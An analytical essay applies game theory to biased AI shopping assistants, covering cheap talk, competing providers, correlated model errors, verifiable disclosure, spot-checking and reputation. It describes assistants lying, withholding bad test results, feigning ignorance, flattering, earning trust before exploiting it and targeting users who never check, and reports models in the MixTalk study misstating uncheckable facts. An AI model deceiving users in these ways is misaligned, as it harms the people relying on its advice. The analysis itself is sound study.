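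This stops working if one assistant sees the other's answer. Suppose the user needs 0.40 and the first assistant writes "0.52". The second assistant also prefers 0.52 to 0.40, so it repeats the number. In 2001, Krishna and Morgan studied experts who speak in turn. They found that a second expert never helps when both are biased in the same direction and always helps when their biases are opposed, though even then one statement from each does not reveal everything they know. A user who asks one chatbot to critique another's answer would therefore do better with a critic that has the opposite bias.

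Suppose the other assistant belongs to a bargain site and wants her to buy 0.12 less than she needs. If she asks the two separately, she can keep both honest by responding to any disagreement between them with a purchase that the liar would regret, whichever one it is. For example, when the retailer's assistant names the higher number, at least one of two purchases always works: the weakest laptop in the shop or the strongest. Wolitzky calls this response "shooting the senders", and cites a theorem by Ambrus and Takahashi that a fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when such a purchase is available for every pair of conflicting reports.

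Equilibria of this kind require that honest assistants never disagree. Suppose instead that each assistant occasionally misjudges the user's need, with equal probability. When they disagree, she can't tell which one is wrong, so her best purchase is the midpoint of their two numbers. An assistant that knows she needs 0.40 can then write "0.64" while the other writes "0.40", and she buys 0.52, the amount that maximizes the first assistant's payoff. Battaglini (2002) showed that if the biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of the one-number model is robust to small chances of error. Language models make many honest mistakes, so this method probably won't help a user much.

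### Asking about two needs

Battaglini's more hopeful result applies when the user's needs have two or more dimensions. Suppose she needs a certain amount of power and a certain screen size, and neither scale has limits. A chip maker's assistant is biased toward selling her more power than she needs but has no bias about the screen. A screen maker's assistant is biased toward selling her a larger screen than she needs but has no bias about power. She asks the chip maker's assistant about the screen and the screen maker's assistant about power, and both answer truthfully.

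The method also works when the biases overlap. Suppose a retailer's assistant, biased toward selling her 0.10 more of each feature, replaces the screen maker's. The chip maker's assistant is still biased toward 0.12 more power. She asks the retailer's assistant how much power she needs, and the chip maker's assistant for the total of power and screen size. If she needs 0.40 of power and 0.60 of screen, the honest answers are 0.40 and 1.00, and she subtracts to get the screen size.

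| What the assistants report | She buys (power, screen) | Chip maker's assistant's loss | Retailer's assistant's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.0144 | 0.0200 |
| Chip maker's assistant raises the total to 1.10 | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.0244 | 0.0100 |
| Retailer's assistant raises power to 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.0104 | 0.0400 |

The chip maker's assistant can change only the screen size, on which it agrees with her. The retailer's assistant cannot change the total, so it can change only the balance between the two features, about which it has no bias.

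In general, write the user's need as a vector θ and the two biases as vectors b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub>. Each assistant reports the component of θ that lies along the *other* assistant's bias. Any false report then moves her purchase by some step s at right angles to the liar's own bias b, and the liar's loss is

|b|² + |s|²,

which is smallest when s is zero. (Wolitzky's notes have each sender report the component at right angles to its own bias, which is the same thing only if the two biases are themselves at right angles.)

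The user has to know the direction of each assistant's bias, meaning what it is trying to sell her, but not its strength. The method fails if the biases lie along one line, as they would for two retailers that both earn more on better machines in the same proportions. The method tolerates occasional mistakes because any pair of answers could be honest, so the user never has to punish the assistants for disagreeing.

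Combining biased advisers' answers to learn the whole truth works only if every combination of answers is possible. Suppose a user is choosing a laptop, and no laptop can have much of both power and battery life. An assistant that favours power might understate how much battery life the user needs, to make room for more power. Ambrus and Takahashi showed that when the possible needs fill a bounded region with a smooth edge, no fully revealing equilibrium survives small errors. Wolitzky thinks partial revelation is the realistic outcome with several advisers, and notes that economists have done little work on it.

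### When providers compete

Those results are about cheap talk. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study competition between AI providers that commit to their models' policies. The game has four steps:

1. Each provider fixes a *conversation rule*, which determines how its model replies at every point in a conversation.
2. The user sees all the rules and plans how to question the models.
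3. The models learn facts that bear on her decision, and she talks to each of them privately.
4. She acts, and her action and the true state determine everyone's payoff.

Write u(a, y) for the user's payoff from action a in state y, and U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) for provider i's. The main assumption is that there are weights w<sub>i</sub>, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

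|Σ w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. The set of all such weighted averages is the *convex hull* of the providers' payoffs, so the condition says that the user's payoff lies within ε of the hull, apart from a constant. No single provider has to share her aims.

Two assistants with biases of +b and −b meet the condition exactly. With a weight of one half on each, their average payoff is

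−½(a − θ − b)² − ½(a − θ + b)² = −(a − θ)² − b².

This is the user's payoff minus the constant b², so ε is zero. Biases of different sizes can also cancel. For example, biases of +0.12 and −0.04 cancel when weighted by 1/4 and 3/4.

If both biases are positive, no weights can cancel them. The weighted average payoff is that of an assistant whose bias b̄ lies between the two. It contains an extra term, 2b̄(a − θ), which cannot be part of the constant because it changes with the user's purchase. With biases of 0.04 and 0.12, it is best to put all the weight on 0.04, which leaves an ε of 0.08.

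By the theorem, the user's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium between the providers is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give her. This holds if an aligned model could tell her enough to identify her best action. In the case with two positive biases, the theorem guarantees only that she loses at most 0.16, which is useless because she would lose 0.083 with no advice.

With squared losses, a single committed assistant would reveal everything, so adding a competitor wouldn't give the user more information. Competition does matter in the following example. A user must buy one of two laptops, A or B. Exactly one suits her, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Each maker's assistant earns 1 if she buys the right laptop, plus 2 if she buys its own maker's. Suppose only A's assistant exists and she buys A when she is indifferent. The assistant earns 2.5 on average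 by staying silent and 2 by being honest, so it stays silent and she buys the right laptop half of the time.

Now B's assistant advises her too. Either assistant could reveal everything and earn 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, so in equilibrium each must earn at least 2, and the two together at least 4. She always buys one laptop, so together they earn 2 in commission plus twice the probability that she chooses correctly. This total reaches 4 only if she chooses correctly with probability 1.

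The general proof has the same structure. Any provider could switch to the rule that an aligned model would use, and the user would then act the same way whichever provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains from switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs does not rise. That average is within ε of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so her equilibrium payoff is at most 2ε below what the aligned model would give her.

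Competition does not help the user if the assistants share an interest in selling. Suppose two committed assistants each earn a commission whenever the user buys the laptop that suits 30 per cent of users. If both follow the rule that sells 60 laptops per 100 users and mislead the same people, neither can earn more by being more honest, and the user gains nothing by asking both instead of one.

### What the guarantee assumes

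The providers also have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge who earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor always prefers a conviction and a defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal, but each gains more from their preferred verdict when it is correct. Their payoffs add up to the judge's, so the condition holds.

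If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge gets 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer, whereas full information would give her 2. A user who consults two chatbots may be in the same position if each company designs its chatbot as if users consulted no other source.

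In another version of the game, the user evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one, as an employer might before signing a contract. The same bound holds, and it no longer requires that an aligned model could convey her best action. If the chosen model served her badly, some other provider would gain by offering the rule she would most like. But she has to judge correctly which model serves her best, because if she prefers the one that pleases her most, the providers will compete to please her instead.

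Collina and colleagues acknowledge that finding an equilibrium may be computationally implausible and that users may not draw the right conclusions from what they read. They defend assuming commitment because today's models have fixed weights, and they expect cheap talk to become more relevant as AI agents change over time.

### Testing the condition on ratings and polls

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of imperfect models can come close to a person's preferences. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt that stood in for the human user. The same model then rated them under 100 rewordings of that prompt, which stood in for 100 imperfect advisers. In another test, the preferences to match were people's average ratings of each film in a public dataset.

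| Target | Reduction in squared error, compared with the best single adviser | Advisers with positive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements | about 52% | about 18 of 100 |
| Film ratings | about 75% | about 26 of 100 |

The weights mattered, because a plain average of all 100 advisers predicted film ratings less accurately than the best single adviser did. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any single model did.

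These results are weak evidence about a market. The tests used one model with 100 prompts in place of 100 companies, and in the moral test the same model also played the human. The theorem requires the error to be small for every action in every state, but the tests measured average error. A model's ratings also reflect its opinions rather than what its developer gains from a user's choice.

Collina and colleagues also simulated competition between up to six advisers in small games with made-up or film-based payoffs. The user's payoff in the worst equilibrium never fell below the bound and sometimes equalled it. Adding a second adviser brought a significant improvement in most cases. These results confirm the mathematics, but the simulated providers chose their rules by calculation, and no language model gave the advice.

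### One policy for everyone, or one for each user

Real providers serve many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether competition can serve them all. It compares providers that can set a separate policy for each user, as a chatbot with memory might, with providers that must use one policy for everyone, as with an open-weight model that anyone can download.

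A simple case of the construction has two users, Ann and Beth, who each face the same ten options. The same option is worth 1 to both, and the others are worth nothing. Each can also take a safe default worth 0.2, which is better than guessing. Company A earns 1/4 if Ann finds the right option and 3/4 if Beth takes the default. Company B has the same payoffs with Ann and Beth swapped.

If each company uses one policy for everybody, it tells Ann and Beth the same thing. When both companies say nothing, each earns 3/4. A company that revealed the right option would earn only 1/4, so silence is an equilibrium, and both users get 0.2. With separate policies for each user, company A gains by informing Ann and company B gains by informing Beth. Both users then get 1 and each company earns 1/4, so the companies would be better off if both stayed silent.

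The theorem for separate policies requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of parts, one for each user. Each user's payoff must also be close to a combination, with no negative weights, of the parts that concern her. Under these conditions, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned model that has the information all the providers share. New users with different aims don't weaken this guarantee when policies are separate, but they can when there is a single policy. In one single-policy example, adding another user lowers the original user's payoff from 1 to 2/3.

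This favourable view of personalisation depends on competition. A provider without rivals can use what it knows about each user to mislead her more effectively, and a chatbot that remembers her opinions can flatter her more precisely. In the model, competition protects her because she compares the policies on offer and can tell which is best for her.

Collina and colleagues checked their conditions against American polls from 2017 and 2021, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Combinations of more models fitted each group's answers better, but some groups were harder to fit than others. Among ideological groups, the very conservative were consistently the hardest.

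### Whether different models make different mistakes

One argument for the convex-hull condition is that developers all aim at what users want and miss in different directions. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, this means that each provider's payoff is an independent random draw whose average is the user's payoff. A plain average of k providers is then within ε of the user's payoff everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

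k > ln(2nm/δ) / (2ε²),

where n is the number of actions, m is the number of states and payoffs run from 0 to 1. For ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this asks for 415 providers. Fewer may be enough, since the formula is cautious, but the argument fails if the errors are not independent.

The evidence suggests that different models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

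| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A user who chooses the two best models on the market may be choosing two that share many errors. Many models on the leaderboards are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

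Chance is a low baseline for comparison, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. The figures also do not show how often two models are wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both how often two models are wrong together and how often their wrong answers match. It takes the cases where at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

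Suppose two assistants each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the measure is 4 per cent, and an answer on which they agree is right 98 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 12 per cent of questions and, when both are wrong, choose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. The measure is then 26 per cent, and an answer on which they agree is right 91 per cent of the time. Agreement is still good evidence, but a user who treats the assistants as independent will think an agreed answer has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong when it is 9 per cent.

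Smaller studies of later models found much the same, with some exceptions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident in it. The sample is very small, one of the comparisons was not statistically significant, and some of the questions may have been faulty. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared five models on 500 everyday calculations and found more variety. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pattern of answers correlated at only about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most other models.

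Shared errors also limit what a user gains by asking one model to check another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company.

Advisers can share a mistake without sharing an interest. Two models may both get a chemistry question wrong because they learned from the same faulty textbook, even though neither developer gains from the error. Battaglini's method and the convex-hull condition deal with differences in what the advisers want, so they cannot supply a fact that none of the advisers knows.

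Flattery is more likely to be a shared interest, since users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and any provider can profit from that preference. Suppose provider i's payoff is

U<sub>i</sub> = u + g<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub>f,

where g<sub>i</sub> is its own commercial interest, f measures how far the user's action follows the opinion she started with, and s<sub>i</sub> is how much the provider gains from that. Competition between drug companies or laptop makers may make the g<sub>i</sub> cancel. But if every s<sub>i</sub> is positive, every weighted average of them is at least as large as the smallest, so adding more providers of this kind cannot remove the bias.

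Kim and colleagues' data cannot show how large the shared part is, because the multiple-choice tests don't tell the models which answer a user would like. An experimenter could measure it by giving several companies' models the same questions with and without a user's stated opinion, and comparing how far each model's answers move. If they all move towards the user's opinion, she would do better to add one adviser biased towards a different view than several more biased towards hers. For example, if she is asking about a quarrel with her sister, that adviser could be a chatbot that has heard only the sister's side.

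## Claims the user can check, and reputation

A user who doubts all her advisers can still check some of what they tell her by running the code, opening the citation or redoing the sum. Such claims do not fit Farrell's definition of cheap talk, which requires that nobody can verify the message. Kartik describes two extremes. In cheap talk the sender can lie freely, while in *verifiable disclosure* it can withhold information but cannot lie. Chatbot answers usually fall in between. A user can confirm in seconds that a cited article exists, but may need an hour to find out whether it supports the claim.

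### Why silence can reveal everything

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a sceptical receiver can learn everything a sender knows if the sender can prove it. Suppose a laptop's battery lasts 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 hours, each equally likely. The shopping assistant has the result of an independent test, which it can show the user or withhold. Its objective is to make her expect as long a battery life as possible.

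If the assistant never showed the result, she would expect the average, 8 hours. An assistant with a result of 10 or 12 would then do better to show it. Once she knows this, silence means 4, 6 or 8, and she expects 6 hours. An assistant with a result of 8 now shows it too, which lowers her expectation after silence to 5 hours, so an assistant with a result of 6 also shows it. Silence can now only mean 4 hours. Economists call this *unravelling*. With cheap talk, the same assistant would claim 12 hours every time, so she would learn nothing from the claim.

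Being able to prove a claim can help the assistant or hurt it. Under the commission contract with a prior of 40 per cent, the assistant sold no laptops through cheap talk. If it can prove that a laptop suits the user, it sells to the 40 users in 100 for whom that is true. But suppose a retailer loses more when the user expects a short battery life than it gains when she expects a long one. That retailer would prefer that nobody had tested the battery. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) states more generally that the sender may do better in every equilibrium with verifiable messages than in any cheap-talk equilibrium, or may do worse in every one.

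Unravelling requires the user to know that the assistant has the result and which way the assistant is biased. Showing and confirming the result must also take almost no effort.

### When the assistant may not know

A language model often lacks the figure a user wants and cannot prove this. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when a sender cannot prove it is uninformed, the receiver cannot tell whether silence means the sender has no information or is withholding it.

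Suppose the assistant has the test result 75 per cent of the time and withholds it if it is 4 or 6 hours. Of 100 such assistants, 25 have no result, and their laptops last 8 hours on average. Another 30 are hiding a result of 4 or 6, and their laptops last 5 hours on average. A user who hears nothing therefore expects (25 × 8 + 30 × 5)/55, or about 6.4 hours. Silence is better for the assistant than showing a 6 but worse than showing an 8, so unravelling stops with results of 4 and 6 still hidden.

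| Chance that the assistant has the result | Results it withholds | Battery life she expects after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 at most | 4.0 hours |
| 90% | 4 | 5.4 hours |
| 75% | 4 and 6 | 6.4 hours |
| 50% | 4 and 6 | 7.1 hours |

Training a model to admit ignorance may make this problem worse, because the more often "I don't have that figure" is true, the less users will suspect it when it is false. A user who can see which documents the assistant has opened can judge such a claim better, because she knows what it could have told her.

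A sender may stay silent for reasons other than ignorance. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines such reasons into a cost or benefit of disclosure that only the sender knows. It finds that uncertainty about this cost can lead senders to disclose unfavourable news systematically. An assistant would have such a benefit if its developer rewarded it for showing every test result, good or bad.

Evidence can also be coarse. For example, a certificate might prove only that the battery lasts at least 8 hours. Games with coarse evidence can have several equilibria, and according to *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026), most economists then select the one that is best for the receiver. The paper instead examines which equilibria survive when a group of sender types can break away together by showing evidence that none of the remaining types could produce. It covers senders that want the same thing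 in every state, such as an assistant on commission.

### How often the user has to check

In a disclosure game, a false claim is impossible. A chatbot can make one, and the user has to spend time finding out.

Take the commission contract again, with a prior of 40 per cent. Before buying, the user can now find out whether "it suits you" is true, at a cost of c to herself. If she catches a false claim, she leaves, and the assistant suffers a penalty F, such as the loss of her future custom. If she checks a share r of recommendations, a false one earns the assistant (1 − r) − rF on average, while admitting that the laptop is unsuitable earns it 0. Checking therefore just deters a false claim when

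r = 1/(1 + F).

With a penalty of 3, the user has to check one recommendation in four. If the only consequence of a caught lie is the lost sale, she has to check every time, because the assistant risks nothing by lying.

But if the assistant were always honest, the user would have no reason to check. She would stop, and the false claims would return. In equilibrium, the assistant makes just enough false claims to keep her checking sometimes. If a share f of its recommendations is false, she gains 1 − 2f on average by buying unchecked and 1 − f − c by checking first. These are equal when f = c.

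| Cost of checking | False recommendations | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 30% | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 |

If the cost of checking, c, is one half or more, checking isn't worthwhile for the user and the game is cheap talk again. Below one half, the share of false recommendations is f = c, which doesn't depend on the penalty. A heavier penalty just makes the user check less often.

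The user would do better if she could commit to checking. Suppose a browser extension checks a random sample of slightly more than a quarter of recommendations, and keeps doing so even if it never finds anything wrong. With a penalty of 3 and a checking cost of 0.10, this makes the assistant honest and raises the user's average gain from 0.36 to 0.39. As with promised refunds, this works only if the retailer or developer adjusts the assistant in response.

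### Language models with a budget for checking

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested language models in a game called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim, each scored from 0 to 4. It reports any number of them, truthfully or not, and adds a short persuasive statement. The receiver can then use tools to check some of the sender's claims, but not others, before it estimates every fact.

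Tools exist for only half of the facts, and some give unreliable results. The receiver may use between two and eight checks, depending on the version, and each check lowers its score. Each fact the sender states lowers the sender's score. The sender is rewarded for an accurate estimate by the receiver on some facts and for a high estimate on others. If a fully reliable tool contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for that game, and the deductions for its claims still apply.

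This penalty can deter lies with few checks. If honesty earns the sender 0.5 and an undetected lie earns 0.6, a one-in-six chance of a check removes the expected gain from lying.

Five models played one another in both roles in 30 versions of the game, with 90 games for each pairing at each size. The table gives results for the smaller games. The misstatement columns measure how far the sender's claims were from the truth, weighted by how much each fact mattered to the sender.

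| Model | Payoff as sender | Misstatement, checkable facts | Misstatement, other facts | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
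| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Three of the four models that made false claims distorted the facts receivers couldn't check more than the ones they could. GPT-4.1-mini misstated nothing and scored only 0.06 less than the best sender. In the larger games, receivers caught Kimi's false claims more often, and Grok overtook Kimi. Grok made false claims to a similar extent, but receivers caught them far less often.

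As receivers, the models were almost equally accurate. Their payoffs differed because some spent much more on checking, and GPT-4.1-mini lost more from checking than it gained from being accurate. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok a summary of how often the tournament's best receivers had checked each fact, and a limit on how many checks it could make. In the larger games it then spent 19 per cent less on checking, and its payoff rose by 6.5 per cent without any loss of accuracy.

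Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are better senders tend to be worse receivers. This holds for four of the models, but GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both roles, and across all five models the correlation between average payoffs in the two roles is positive. Five models are too few to establish how the two skills are related.

To isolate the effect of checking, the match between Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver was replayed under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and the receiver had no tools, Grok's false claims increased sharply. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every fact Grok mentioned, the false claims largely disappeared, but Grok left out unfavourable facts. The receiver was most accurate under these disclosure rules and least accurate without tools.

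Under unravelling, leaving facts out should not work, because the receiver assumes the worst about whatever is missing. The models often did not assume the worst. In the larger MixTalk games, every sender left out at least half of the facts, weighted by importance, yet Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, as receivers, estimated the missing facts at almost exactly their prior averages. This was not necessarily naive, because stating a fact carried a penalty, and a sender could have left facts out to avoid it.

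Both players in these games were language models. The prompt gave each of them the other's incentives and the list of facts the receiver could check, and it instructed the sender to persuade. The results therefore show what models can do with checkable claims when instructed to persuade, but they are little evidence of how people would check a shopping assistant's claims. Newer releases have since overtaken all five models.

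### Honest until it pays to lie

A user who can't check a claim in advance may still find out later whether it was true. If she consults the same adviser again, its record can affect whether she believes it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an adviser whose motives the receiver does not know. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and it may eventually benefit from using that credibility to mislead the receiver.

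A small example, simpler than Sobel's model, shows the logic. A user consults an assistant once a week for four weeks. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is on her side and a 40 per cent chance that it is hostile, meaning it gains whatever she loses. In each of the first three weeks, she gains 1 by acting on true advice and loses 1 by acting on false advice. In the fourth week, she gains or loses 10. She always learns afterwards whether the advice was true, and she ignores the assistant once she has caught it lying.

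If the hostile assistant lies in the first week, it gains 1 and never gets another chance. If it tells the truth for three weeks, it loses 3 but then gains 10 from one lie in the fourth, so it waits. The user is right to follow the advice even in the fourth week, because with a 60 per cent chance that the assistant is friendly, her expected gain is 2. But she has learned nothing from the three honest weeks, since a friendly assistant and a hostile one would both have told the truth. If all four stakes had been 1, the hostile assistant would have lied in the first week, and she would have lost only 1 in finding out that it was hostile.

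Good behaviour is informative only if a bad adviser might have behaved differently. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) give a five-round example adapted from work by David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board fills a post one round at a time. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board, while a riskier one is worth 1 if he behaves well and 0 if he does not. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the riskier candidate prefers to behave well. If there were only one round, the board would hire the safe candidate.

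In a five-round game, the board hires the riskier candidate in each of the first four rounds. If he is the bad type, he behaves well in the first three, behaves well with probability one half in the fourth, and would behave badly in the fifth. The board's belief that he is the good type stays at one third through the first three rounds. Good behaviour in the fourth raises it to one half, which is just enough for the board to consider hiring him again. The board still gains, because for several rounds even a bad candidate with a reputation to protect is worth more than the safe one.

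Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study secret intelligence sources, note that early trust-building typically precedes exploitation, a pattern economists find in many settings. An assistant's accuracy on small questions is therefore weak evidence about how it will advise a user on a large one, if its interests there differ from hers.

### Why the user has to compromise

If the user instead knows the assistant's motives and consults it indefinitely, she could threaten to ignore it forever after a single lie. This threat makes honesty an equilibrium and gives her the best possible payoff if both care enough about the future. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that she would carry it out, because ignoring the assistant hurts her too and both would rather start afresh after a lie.

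They therefore consider only *weakly renegotiation-proof* equilibria, in which play never reaches a point where both parties would prefer to switch to what the same equilibrium prescribes after some other history. They prove that the receiver's payoff in these equilibria is always some distance below her best.

While the user punishes the assistant for a lie, she must do at least as well as she did before it, or she and the assistant would both agree to forget the lie. If she was getting her best possible payoff before, she must also get it during the punishment, which she can do only if the assistant tells the truth and she believes it. But if she believes the assistant, it can profit by lying again, so the punishment doesn't work.

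The proof needs the two parties to disagree in at least some cases and the user to have a different best action in each state. (With infinitely many states it also needs a continuity condition.)

One of their examples resembles the laptop shop. Two thirds of products are of low quality, the seller earns 1 per sale, and the buyer gets 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. If they meet only once, the buyer never buys and gets 2/3. If the seller is honest and the buyer follows the advice, the buyer gets 1 and the seller gets 1/3. Among efficient outcomes, where neither party could gain without the other losing, only those that give the buyer between 2/3 and 5/6 survive renegotiation.

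The players reach an outcome just below 5/6 if the seller always tells the truth and the buyer follows the advice slightly less than three quarters of the time. The rest of the time she buys regardless of what the seller says, so the seller earns a little over 1/2. If the seller lies, the buyer stops making these extra purchases and refuses to buy at all about half of the time. The seller loses sales under this punishment, but the buyer is no worse off, so she has no reason to end it.

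The compromise can also be less honest, with the seller slightly distorting the truth and the buyer knowingly accepting this. Either way, she accepts a higher price or an occasional product that doesn't suit her in exchange for the seller's information.

Kivinen and Kuzmics show that in the uniform-quadratic game, some equilibria survive in which the user buys an amount slightly less than halfway from her own ideal to the assistant's. At a bias of b = 0.12, her loss is then just under b²/4, or 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for the best single piece of advice and 0.0144 if she delegates the decision. Repeated dealings can therefore help her much more than a cleverer reading of one message, though some loss remains.

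### Whether users see enough

These results require the user to learn the true state afterwards. Kivinen and Kuzmics assume at first that both players see each other's full strategies, but argue that their main result only requires the state, the message and the action to be revealed after each round. A programmer sees most of this within minutes. A laptop buyer may not buy another for years, and a user who asks about something like the effect of a tariff may never learn the true state.

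A rough calculation shows how much the incentive to be honest depends on how likely the user is to return. Suppose an honest assistant on commission sells to 40 per cent of visitors. If there is a 90 per cent chance after each visit that the user returns for another purchase, her future custom is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 commissions. A false recommendation earns one commission now. If she leaves for good when she discovers a lie, honesty earns more as long as she would discover at least 28 per cent of lies. With a 75 per cent chance that she returns, she has to discover 83 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, her future custom is worth only 0.4 commissions, so lying earns more even if she discovers every lie.

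The user also has to tell a lie from a mistake. In the repeated game, the sender knows the state, so a wrong message proves dishonesty, but a language model can recommend the wrong laptop by mistake. Suppose an honest assistant's recommendations are wrong 10 per cent of the time and a dishonest one's 60 per cent. A user who was 80 per cent sure the assistant was honest should be only 40 per cent sure after one wrong recommendation. If she stops using the assistant at that point, she will often be giving up an honest one.

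Reviews can help, because thousands of buyers together see far more outcomes than one buyer does. But a review of a shopping assistant is useful only if the reviewer dealt with the same assistant, and it is not obvious what counts as the same assistant.

### A model, a version or a company

Following Wilson, Salonen and Wiberg list four conditions for reputation to matter: there are several parties, one of them has private information that persists over time, that party acts repeatedly, and it cannot commit to its actions in advance. A human adviser with a lasting motive meets all four. With a chatbot, the conditions apply to different things.

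A particular version of a model behaves consistently enough for its past answers to predict its next ones, but it earns nothing from future business, and its developer may retire it within months. The developer does have future income to protect. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), who study reputations for honesty, note that a firm's brand suffers when customers' experience does not match the expectations its advertising created. But the developer can replace the version or its instructions overnight.

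The user therefore has evidence about the version, but it is the company that has an incentive to be honest. After an update, she can use the old record mainly to infer what behavior the company used to find profitable. If the retailer has since introduced a commission, years of good advice may be no better evidence than the three honest weeks in the example. A company that plans to leave the market or urgently needs cash has less reason to protect its reputation.

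When a retailer runs its assistant on another company's model, a user who gets bad advice may not know which company is responsible. If she blames the model's developer for advice that came from the retailer's instructions, the retailer keeps its reputation and has less reason to change the instructions.

A company can have a good reputation without being honest with every user. An assistant with a memory could learn which users run the code, open the citations and write reviews, and make false claims only to the others. If the assistant can't tell which users check its claims, their checking also protects the rest. Independent testers can protect them too, if the assistant can't tell testers from customers.
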